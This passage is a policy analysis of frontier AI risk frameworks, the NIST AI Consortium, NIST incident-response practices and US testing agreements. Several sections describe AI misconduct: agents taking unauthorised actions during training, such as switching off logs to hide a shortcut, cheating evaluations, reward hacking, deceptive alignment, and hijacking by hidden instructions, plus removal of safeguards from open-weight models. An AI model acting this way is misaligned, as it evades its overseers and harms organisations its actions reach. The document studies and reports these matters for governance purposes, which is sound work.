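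If the criminal groups in the SaferAI example can download the model and remove its safeguards, the one-in-40 barrier disappears and the yearly risk returns to roughly 33%. One expert team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for groups that lack the skill. Tse and colleagues therefore argue for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, and for testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model instead of how it behaves on release day.

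These frameworks describe today's safeguards as fragile. "Unlearning" techniques, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better because the model never learns anything that could be reactivated, though a user can still give it the missing information.

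To decide whether a release crosses a threshold, Tse and colleagues weigh four things:

- the environment in which people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do without safeguards
- how well society could withstand the harm

They recommend a "holistic judgment" across all four instead of a separate test for each. An advantage over SaferAI's method is that a developer can apply this today without making up a figure such as 2%. But two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an outsider would have no figure to challenge.

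Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used the lines to test models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers covered seven areas of risk and found no model past a red line. Most of the models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the one for cyberattacks. Those results are now out of date, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* includes tests of later models in five areas. In August 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on Concordia AI's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold.

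Z.AI contributed to the companion. As a developer, it knows which safeguards are practical, but it also has a commercial interest in the rules for releasing weights. Tse and colleagues present its release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staged access, in which selected security partners tested the model first and the weights came last. Their source is a social media post by Z.AI. They also leave out loss-of-control risks, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes these worse than they are for closed models. That may be right, and they promise to add these risks if the evidence changes, but the omission suits Z.AI because it releases weights.

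They still address alignment. They warn that models with long internal reasoning have more scope for deceptive alignment, and they ask developers to disclose whether their monitoring covers the full chain of reasoning or only the final answer. A regulator could adopt that request almost unchanged.

### Borrowing, contact and resemblance

In most documented cases of borrowing, outside drafters drew on the work of public bodies. Barrett and colleagues openly built on NIST's framework. SaferAI compared its four components with NIST's four functions and followed NIST in treating governance as a separate component. Tse and colleagues cite the AI safety framework of TC260, a Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity, on the duties of open-source communities.

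The drafters also borrow from each other and from companies. Campos and colleagues cite the Berkeley profile. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a different safety margin, citing a paper on risk thresholds by five of the profile's authors. The Chinese yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced it as an extension of existing safeguard policies, including Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

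It is much harder to show that an official text took anything from these three frameworks. The best candidate is China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The country's internet regulator guided the work, and TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the acknowledgements include leading research labs. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, later praised the framework in a commentary on the regulator's website. This shows that the regulator and the research community were in touch, but it doesn't identify a clause that came from the laboratory.

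Similarity is even weaker evidence of borrowing. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks, both of which Framework 2.0 had covered in July. The timing is consistent with borrowing, but both risks are widely discussed internationally, so the regulator could have taken them from almost any source.

Drafters' claims about their own influence deserve the same scrutiny. According to the university web page of Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, "international AI safety institutions" adopted the test report by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), but the page doesn't name any of them. "Adopted" could mean that an institute uses the tests or merely that someone there cited the report.

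The evidence for Berkeley and SaferAI likewise shows only contact and shared ideas. NIST encourages outside profiles, so Berkeley's is welcome, but it is not official. SaferAI has published alongside standards bodies, but so far no official text has been shown to take a provision from its framework. Such a text may exist, especially in Europe, where many outsiders contributed to the drafts, though similar vocabulary would not be enough to prove the borrowing.

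An official should also not treat agreement among the three texts as independent confirmation, because they come from one circle of specialists and are closer to one expert opinion than to three. Staff of SaferAI, Concordia AI and the Berkeley centre together wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Stephen Casper of Harvard commented on both SaferAI's framework and the open-weight companion, and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory on the steering committee, beside an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Tse and colleagues cite the Consensus as scientific support for the urgency of their own work. This overlap is not improper, since the field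 is small and its specialists naturally review one another's work.

### The 2023 dispute over NIST and RAND

Members of Congress took up the question of influence in 2023. In October, President Biden's executive order gave NIST new work on AI safety, and NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute. On 14 December, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about research funding for the institute. Chairman Frank Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the letter, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. The members wanted details of how NIST would award and oversee the money, Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. They also expected recipients to meet the same scientific standards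 as other federally funded researchers.

The members did not name any planned recipient. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, identified RAND as one. RAND is a large American think tank that has long done research for the government. The members had cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity in a footnote as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

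DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) described deep ties between RAND and technology billionaires and others close to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give priority to preventing catastrophes. It also said that RAND had played an important advisory role in shaping Biden's order. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work with roots in effective altruism, funded RAND and other think tanks. Critics feared that a private funder's priorities could shape government policy through a think tank that looked neutral.

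In the same news report, NIST's spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring a competitive process for joint research and had not made a decision. NIST officials had briefed committee staff on 2 November, but the spokesperson would not say whether the officials had told the staff about a plan to work with RAND. RAND did not respond to questions about a partnership.

The case for improper influence was weak. It rested partly on anonymous sources, and advising the government is part of a think tank's job. The committee itself had heard RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as a witness that June (House Science Committee, 2023). NIST was also short of money and needed outside researchers. But the members' complaint would have applied to any organisation that NIST picked without a competition and whose research no independent scientists had checked, whoever its donors were.

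Data & Society, a research organization, took up this scientific complaint in February 2024. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter and argued that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. Three of the letter's signatories still wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute funded, and that same month they joined a request for another $10 million for it, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). RAND now has an agreement with the institute's successor.

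Federal rules address some of the members' concerns, at least for grants. Under the government-wide grant rules, as revised in 2024, agencies must run a merit review of applications for discretionary awards, and recipients must disclose potential conflicts of interest to the agency. Agencies can still make some awards without a competition. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside body do research together, does not require a competition.

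None of this shows the public who funds a think tank. American charities file public tax returns but can generally keep donors' names out of them, and agencies do not necessarily publish the conflicts of interest that grant recipients disclose to them. The grant rules also apply only to those who take federal money, so a think tank that writes a framework with private funds and sends it to NIST as a public comment has nothing to disclose under them. NIST could narrow this gap with little effort by asking organisations that submit comments to name their main funders, much as academic journals ask their authors to do.

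## The NIST AI Consortium, a research contract with hundreds of members

More than 280 companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies belong to the NIST AI Consortium, which works on methods for measuring and testing AI. Each member signs a research contract with NIST. NIST chooses the subjects, whereas universities and think tanks that write their own frameworks decide what to write about and when to publish. Consortium members can, however, comment on some texts before the public sees them. The contract also limits what members may say about the consortium, so outsiders have little evidence of who influenced what.

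### Applying to join

An organisation applies by sending NIST a letter of interest that describes the role it wants to play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would bring. NIST estimates that this takes about five minutes. Applicants should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in the letters as confidential.

Only legal entities can join, so an independent researcher has to take part through an organisation. A member must name in its contract everyone who takes part on its behalf, including people who help informally or briefly, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. A university can't add a doctoral student to its team until NIST has signed an amendment. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply, although one aim of the consortium since 2026 has been to promote AI technology developed in the United States.

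NIST selects complete letters first come, first served, but it also screens every applicant by internal procedures that it does not describe. In the first round, which ran from 2 November 2023 to 15 January 2024, NIST received over 600 letters. By 8 February it had admitted more than 200 organisations, or about one applicant in three, and it later admitted others from that round. NIST told latecomers in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) to watch for an announcement, and it did not invite new letters until May 2026. There is now no deadline, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year.

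NIST does not rank applicants by the quality of their research, so this is not the kind of competition that members of the House Science Committee had in mind when they wrote to NIST in December 2023. But the committee was concerned about research funding, and a federal laboratory cannot pay its partners under this type of contract. Consortium members gain access and perhaps influence, especially if they can spare staff for several task groups.

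### What members sign

Each consortium member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) based on a common template. NIST also uses CRADAs with single partners. Under federal law, NIST can contribute staff, equipment and laboratory space, and the partner can contribute all of these as well as money.

Under the same law, a partner can normally keep the rights to what its own employees invent, while the government receives a free licence to use it. If a university in the consortium invented a way to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test, the university could patent the method, and NIST could use it without paying. A testing company that wanted to follow a standard containing the method might still need the university's permission, which is why standards bodies have patent policies.

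Confidentiality matters more to developers. The law forbids NIST to disclose trade secrets that a partner supplies and lets it withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. A developer therefore has more protection when it describes a security failure to the consortium than when it does so in a public comment. But these rules bind NIST, and others in a task group may work for competitors. A developer's lawyers would want to know what obliges those people to keep what they hear confidential before letting an engineer speak freely.

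The most striking terms restrict what members can say publicly about the consortium. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had one approved statement, which lets them announce that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science but requires them to add that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST instructs them that "any further public statements should not be made" and threatens "appropriate action" against members that ignore this. Members may repost NIST's announcements. A member that plans an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, where staff pass it to the press office for review and clearance.

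Part of this is sensible, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government seal of approval. But the wording covers much more than advertising. Taken literally, it would prevent a university from reporting that a task group had ignored its advice, or a civil society group from explaining why it had left. The limits apply to statements about the consortium, so members should still be free to publish their other research, but the public loses one of the few ways it could learn what happens inside. By contrast, NIST posted the letters it received in the consultation on the risk management framework.

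The early consortium had an annual membership fee of $1,000, which probably no longer applies. NIST's current list of expected contributions includes expertise, models, data, infrastructure and meeting space, but not money, and its FAQs don't mention a fee. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the official notice, describes membership as free, but this is weak evidence, and NIST has not confirmed it in its public guidance on joining.

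Members cannot outvote NIST, but CRADAs commonly let either side withdraw on written notice. When NIST changed the consortium's mission in 2026, it sent existing members an amendment to sign. A member that disliked the new mission could try to persuade NIST or leave.

### Who joined, and what the first two years produced

NIST published the names of the first members in February 2024. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and dozens of universities. Bank of America, Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library also joined, as did several organisations from the previous section, including RAND, Data & Society and SaferAI, which is based in France. Data & Society also criticised the methods of AI safety research as scientifically weak that February. The University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers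 had just adapted NIST's framework to general-purpose models, was not on the first list.

The consortium's breadth is an advantage because few other official bodies bring together the companies that build the most capable models, their critics, and the hospitals and banks that will use the results. But the number of members is a limited measure of what they can contribute. A library and a frontier developer each count as one member, though only the developer can provide test results from an unreleased model.

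*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST's founding notice, listed nine areas of work for the consortium's members. They would help develop benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tools for authenticating digital content. They would also work on testing environments and on criteria for the skills that AI workers need.

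It is hard to say how much of this they did. FedScoop reported that, by May 2026, NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members are now under instructions not to supply that information. In its earlier form, the consortium had a task group on chemical and biological security, and NIST published guidance on related subjects in those years, including its profile for generative AI. Members may well have influenced some of that guidance, but without a public record, outsiders cannot credit them with a particular document.

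The lack of records is hard to reconcile with NIST's promise in the founding notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Those words were still on NIST's page about the consortium in March 2026. On the page that invited new letters that October, NIST used almost the same sentence but left them out. It now promises members a complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, but makes no similar promise to anyone else.

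### The new name and the new task groups

On 29 May 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium had become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST was already using the new name on its website by March. In the official notice, NIST (2026) cited President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan as reasons for the change. The agency expected activities to resume "in earnest" that August.

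NIST also changed the expertise it was looking for. In 2023 it had listed 17 areas, and by October 2026 there were 11. Seven had gone:

- safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- fairness
- red-teaming
- how people and AI systems work together
- methods for studying AI in its social setting

Security vulnerabilities were the only addition. NIST had also written about "aligning AI with our societal norms and values" in the founding notice, but in the 2026 announcement it wrote about measurement, innovation and adoption instead.

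The list of task groups gives a better idea of the actual work. NIST announced six in May and added another later.

| Task group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | "Zero drafts" of standards on testing, which NIST passes on to standards bodies |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA |
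| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science, with priorities among them |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | New methods of measurement and evaluation relevant to these risks |
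| Task Group 8 (added later) | What AI agents can do, and how to monitor and contain them |

BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. In 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk management framework, but a year later NIST gave the BENGAL task group the same subject.

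The consortium still works on dangerous capabilities, although its name no longer includes "safety". The chemical and biological group has restarted, and Task Group 8 deals with agents that escape their operators' control, which is closer to alignment than any of the six original subjects. NIST now describes this work in terms of security and measurement. The social side of the old programme has declined more. Fairness and the study of AI in society no longer appear among the skills NIST wants, and neither is the main subject of any task group, although BENGAL has "bias" in its name.

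PolicyRisk's summary of the notice also lists areas where the consortium may work, including healthcare, energy, agriculture, forensic science and high-security data centres. NIST may set up separate groups for national security research and choose their members at its own discretion. If it does, some of the work on the most dangerous capabilities could move into those groups, where most consortium members and the public cannot follow it.

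### From a workshop to a set of practices

The consortium now contributes to official guidance, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a document for developers whose AI agents do something nobody told them to do. NIST published it on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and helps protect government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

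In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response teams would cover incidents involving AI. NIST already had a general guide to responding to cyberattacks, SP 800-61, but had written it for conventional software.

It began with a one-day workshop on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people from government, companies, universities, standards organisations and civil society took part. NIST invited Neil Thompson of MIT to give the keynote. The other speakers included people from Amazon Web Services, the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The head of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, and a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute also spoke.

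NIST arrived with much of the plan in place, as it had when it opened the consultation on its framework. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harms that AI systems cause when they are misused or malfunction. They proposed one line of work for each category and asked participants what was missing.

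Their examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. This is a standard problem in alignment research, where researchers ask why the model learned to do this and how to train it differently. A team responding to it as an incident needs to know who should notice it, whom they should tell and what evidence they should keep.

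The slides had no separate item for agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, the subject of the October document. The topic became a higher priority within five months, most likely because of incidents that developers disclosed from July onwards, although NIST presented the practices as progress on the Action Plan.

CAISI, NIST's centre for testing frontier models, wrote the document with CISA and the NSA's centre for AI security, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies drew on existing guidance for cyberattacks and on CAISI's experience of secure testing. Members of Task Group 8 gave feedback. If the consortium restarted in August as planned, the members had at most eleven weeks before publication. That may have been enough time for them. By contrast, NIST had opened the drafts of its risk management framework to everyone.

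The practices apply when an agent, without being instructed to, undermines the rules or safeguards its operator has set. For example, they would cover an agent that is asked to fix faulty software and switches off the log that would reveal a shortcut it took. If the agent switched off the log because an attacker had hidden a command in a web page, the practices would not apply, since the drafters treat that action as instructed. The distinction makes sense in theory, but a team that finds the log switched off may not know for days why it happened.

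The ten voluntary practices broadly cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are not an alignment standard, because a developer could follow all ten without showing that its model pursues the right goals. They are based on the assumption that a model will sometimes do something its operator has not authorised. That assumption is reasonable in 2026, and it lets NIST give useful advice without first solving the measurement problem that blocks an alignment standard.

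### The organisations on the receiving end

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes the best-argued criticism, which is that the practices are for the developers whose agents misbehave and largely leave out the organisations those agents harm. Its author is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. Such companies stand to gain if businesses spend more on monitoring AI agents, and much of the article's advice is about such monitoring. The author also praises the document as the first joint government attempt to deal with this kind of failure.

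According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026. The author counted more than 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

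The delays in telling victims support the argument even without the higher count. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Such an organisation would have six days left to save the earliest evidence if it was told after 84 days, and would already have lost that evidence if it was told after four months. Under one of the practices, developers should notify those affected, but the practice is voluntary and gives victims no right to a prompt warning.

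NIST's choice to begin with training and evaluation is defensible, because a short text for a few developers is easier to write than one for every organisation that an agent might reach. The document also states that the practices may apply to companies that use such agents. But the choice of reviewers made the gap in coverage harder to notice. According to MeriTalk, NIST intended Task Group 8 for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, and those organisations would have to pay for faster warnings and wider duties to victims.

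NIST's consortium already included potential reviewers from the other side. Hugging Face was among its first members, and one of the company's staff sat on the May workshop's panel about who should do what when an agent causes an incident. Banks and hospitals in the consortium could have described what they would need in a warning. There is no public sign that NIST asked them about the draft. The agency could easily invite a few such members to comment on the next one.

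### What NIST plans next

NIST published its report on the workshop, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), after the practices. NIST's list of publications dates the report to 2 November (NIST, 2026). It records what participants said and what NIST plans to do, and it imposes no duties.

Participants thought many existing procedures would not work well for AI. A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators cannot always reproduce an incident. They also need records of prompts and outputs, which may contain private or sensitive information. A failing agent may also act faster than people can respond.

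Participants also worried about who holds the evidence after an incident. The technical records may belong to a model developer, a cloud provider or a reseller, and the customer may have no right to see them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to notify customers. These terms would help with part of the problem the Mitiga executive described, but not for an organisation that has no contract with the developer and learns of the agent only after finding it in its systems.

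NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, possibly in two parts that match the categories on the May slides. Part A would cover attacks on AI systems, and Part B, which is less certain, would cover harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to review its guidance on logging and information sharing, and to start a "community of interest" on AI incidents with members from industry, universities and standards organisations. If this community is open to organisations outside the consortium, it could give future victims a better chance to comment than Task Group 8 did.

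The plan has no deadlines, and parts of it were already out of date when NIST published it. It still lists Task Group 8 as a group to be convened, although the group's members had commented on the practices before 16 October. It also includes a separate document of voluntary principles for agents that go beyond their task during training and evaluation, which closely matches the practices NIST had just released. The agency probably finished most of the report before October. NIST has said that later phases of the practices may deal further with AI agents.

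Victims may get more from Congress. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board could examine an incident without relying on the developer's account, though it would not be a regulator.

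## Testing agreements and research grants at the US and UK government institutes

Access to unreleased models for testing comes from agreements between a government institute and a single developer, not from membership of the NIST consortium. The institute is CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. Both depend on developers' consent, and both also work with universities and non-profits. They differ most in funding and in what they publish. Since June 2026, according to several news reports, the Trump administration has kept CAISI from publishing its assessments of particular models.

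### Two kinds of agreement at CAISI

CAISI signs memoranda of understanding with the developers whose models it tests, and research contracts with organisations that help it build the tests. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) set out what each kind provides:

| | Memorandum with a developer | Research contract with another partner |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Frontier developers. UK AISI and the federal purchasing agency, GSA, also have memoranda | METR, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois, Scale AI, the think tank CSIS and others |
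| What CAISI gets | Models before and after release, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can attack the safeguards | Private benchmarks, and company data on how AI use is spreading |
| What the partner gets | Confidential results, which it can use to improve its safeguards | Benchmarks that CAISI has improved |

Many of the research contracts are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), like the consortium's shared contract, but each has only one partner. As NIST describes them, they do not include access to unreleased models. For example, if SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, lends CAISI a private biology test, government staff can run it on an unreleased model that SecureBio may never see.

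OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI did not list the evaluations, so readers can tell from the total that developers were cooperating, but not how deep the tests went or what the companies changed afterwards.

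Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, testing it with the safeguards on would mostly measure its refusals. With the safeguards off, testers can measure how much the model could help an attacker who got past them. They can then test separately how hard the safeguards are to get past. The waiver matters for this second test because a developer's ordinary terms of service usually forbid users from trying to break the safeguards.

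People from other agencies may also see the models. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, homeland security and war. Their experts can take part in evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This is an advantage over a university laboratory, where a chemist without a security clearance may not know which step in making a weapon people usually fail at, and so may not notice that a model's output explains it.

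The public descriptions of these agreements are less clear about publication. NIST's slides describe the sharing of results with developers as confidential. Neither the slides nor the May announcement mentions who may publish a report or whether a developer can veto one. NIST quotes the AI Action Plan as calling for published evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but quotes no similar request for American models. CAISI has issued two reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

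CAISI also has a promotional role that conflicts with its testing. NIST's list of the centre's focus areas starts with spreading AI through the US economy, followed by encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. A bad test result for an American model would make both harder. This doesn't mean CAISI has softened any results.

### A chemistry benchmark from one research contract

One CRADA has produced a benchmark that outsiders can read about. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests and testing infrastructure, announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale published the first result, DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

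According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then put together 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions. The benchmark, DualChem, uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas most earlier benchmarks in this area used openly harmful requests.

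Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models often assessed the seriousness of a question's potential for misuse differently from experts. Even when they identified a question as dual-use, they usually answered it. They did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

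Scale keeps the test data private because models can learn a widely distributed test and then score well without having the underlying skill. But this means other chemists can't check the questions or the marking, so they have to rely on Scale and CAISI. Scale has a stake in the outcome. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cared about, and Meta, a frontier developer, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. CAISI could address both concerns by letting a few outside chemists inspect a sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

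The division of labour is still sensible, because the government knew which risks it was worried about and the company had the people to write and check 600 questions. CAISI would struggle to do this alone in every field on its small budget.

### From testing to written guidance

CAISI also writes guidance on how to run tests, through which its agreements might influence people who never see an unreleased model. In January 2026 it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, and gave the public two months to comment. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, highlights one of its main recommendations, that evaluators first record what they want to measure and how they will use the results. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work poorly for tasks that are subjective, that change, or that involve a person working alongside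 the model.

A companion publication on the statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

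DualChem's numbers show why this matters. A model that gets 402 of the 600 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of 67%. To estimate its generalized accuracy, an evaluator has to allow for the luck of which questions were in the test. If the questions were a random sample, the standard error would be

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of roughly 63% to 71%. And since experts selected the questions, the sample isn't random and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

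NIST recommends considering a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

Because every model answers the same questions, the evaluator can estimate the questions' difficulty and the models' ability together. These estimates help the evaluator judge whether a three-point gap between two models is more than noise, and which questions are too easy or too hard to be useful. The method only works well if the assumed equation roughly fits the data.

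On 24 November 2026 CAISI turned to uplift, which is harder to measure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Outsiders have 90 days to comment, about twice as long as they had for each draft of the AI Risk Management Framework.

Uplift is the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. A benchmark can't measure it directly. A model might answer 67% of chemistry questions correctly and still provide no uplift, if a search engine would have given the same answers. It might also score poorly and provide a lot of uplift to someone who got stuck on the one step it could explain. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't:

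uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose an evaluator gives 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of a dangerous one. Half are randomly assigned to use the model, and everyone can use the internet. Twenty of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +18, so the model may have made no difference. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the evaluator would need about 400 people in each group.

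Few organisations can afford a trial like that for every new model, and a developer may release the next one before it ends. The measured uplift also depends on the trial's design. It will usually be smaller if the comparison group can use last year's model than if it has only a search engine. Participants' expertise matters too, because novices may gain from instructions that experts already know, and experts from advice that novices couldn't follow. Since evaluators can't ethically ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, they have to argue that the harmless task is a good enough substitute. Guidance that settled even some of these choices would make results from different laboratories much easier to compare.

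CAISI's partners are well placed to help. Scale designed its DualChem benchmark partly to study how much a novice could gain from a model, and RAND and SecureBio work on biological risks. Scale published DualChem less than four weeks before the uplift draft appeared, but the timing and the shared subject don't show that CAISI took anything from it. A named credit or a recognisable method in the text would be much better evidence, as would a comparison of the draft with the final version once comments are in.

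SP 2400-801 is guidance on measurement, not an alignment standard. It deals with uplift, which concerns what people can do with a model, and even a perfectly obedient model could help a criminal a great deal. CAISI has come closer to alignment in its work on AI agents. It has published research on how agents cheat in standard evaluations to get higher scores. It has also built an imitation of Google's office software, with thousands of realistic files, to test whether hidden instructions can take over an agent. NIST was planning guidelines on agent security in March 2026, after receiving about 400 responses to its questions on the subject.

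No standard process exists yet for testing agents in realistic settings. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who recently co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the example of booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way. For alignment, the steps often matter more than the result, since an agent can complete its task by doing something its user would never have allowed.

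### How CAISI's public reports stopped

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* claimed that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments the month before. It also claimed that CAISI had little influence on decisions about releasing models, though the evidence for this is considerably weaker.

The earliest detailed account is a Wall Street Journal story from June, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to halt publication while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI testing. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing.

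Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. The Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order. The agreements may well have continued, but the public no longer had official notice of them.

The Associated Press reported independently five months later that CAISI had not resumed publishing the results of its model tests. Members of Congress had asked in August why the reports had stopped. All of these accounts rely at least partly on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main fact, and a five-month halt would be hard to explain as an ordinary delay. The AP's statement that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" goes too far, though, because CAISI could still publish guidance on how to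 test models, even if it could not publish its own results. It helped write the incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, and released the uplift draft in November.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model finds flaws in power-grid software could help an attacker. The best time to publish such a report may be after the utilities have fixed the flaws. Delays and redactions would address most of this risk. A complete halt to publication also hides reassuring results and prevents other researchers from checking the methods. Analysts cited in the Journal's June story thought CAISI's public sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

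CAISI's leadership has been unstable at the same time. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, the third head of the centre to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers thought this might bring CAISI more attention and money. But informal reporting leaves little record of who asked for what, so it would be hard to tell if an official had a finding changed.

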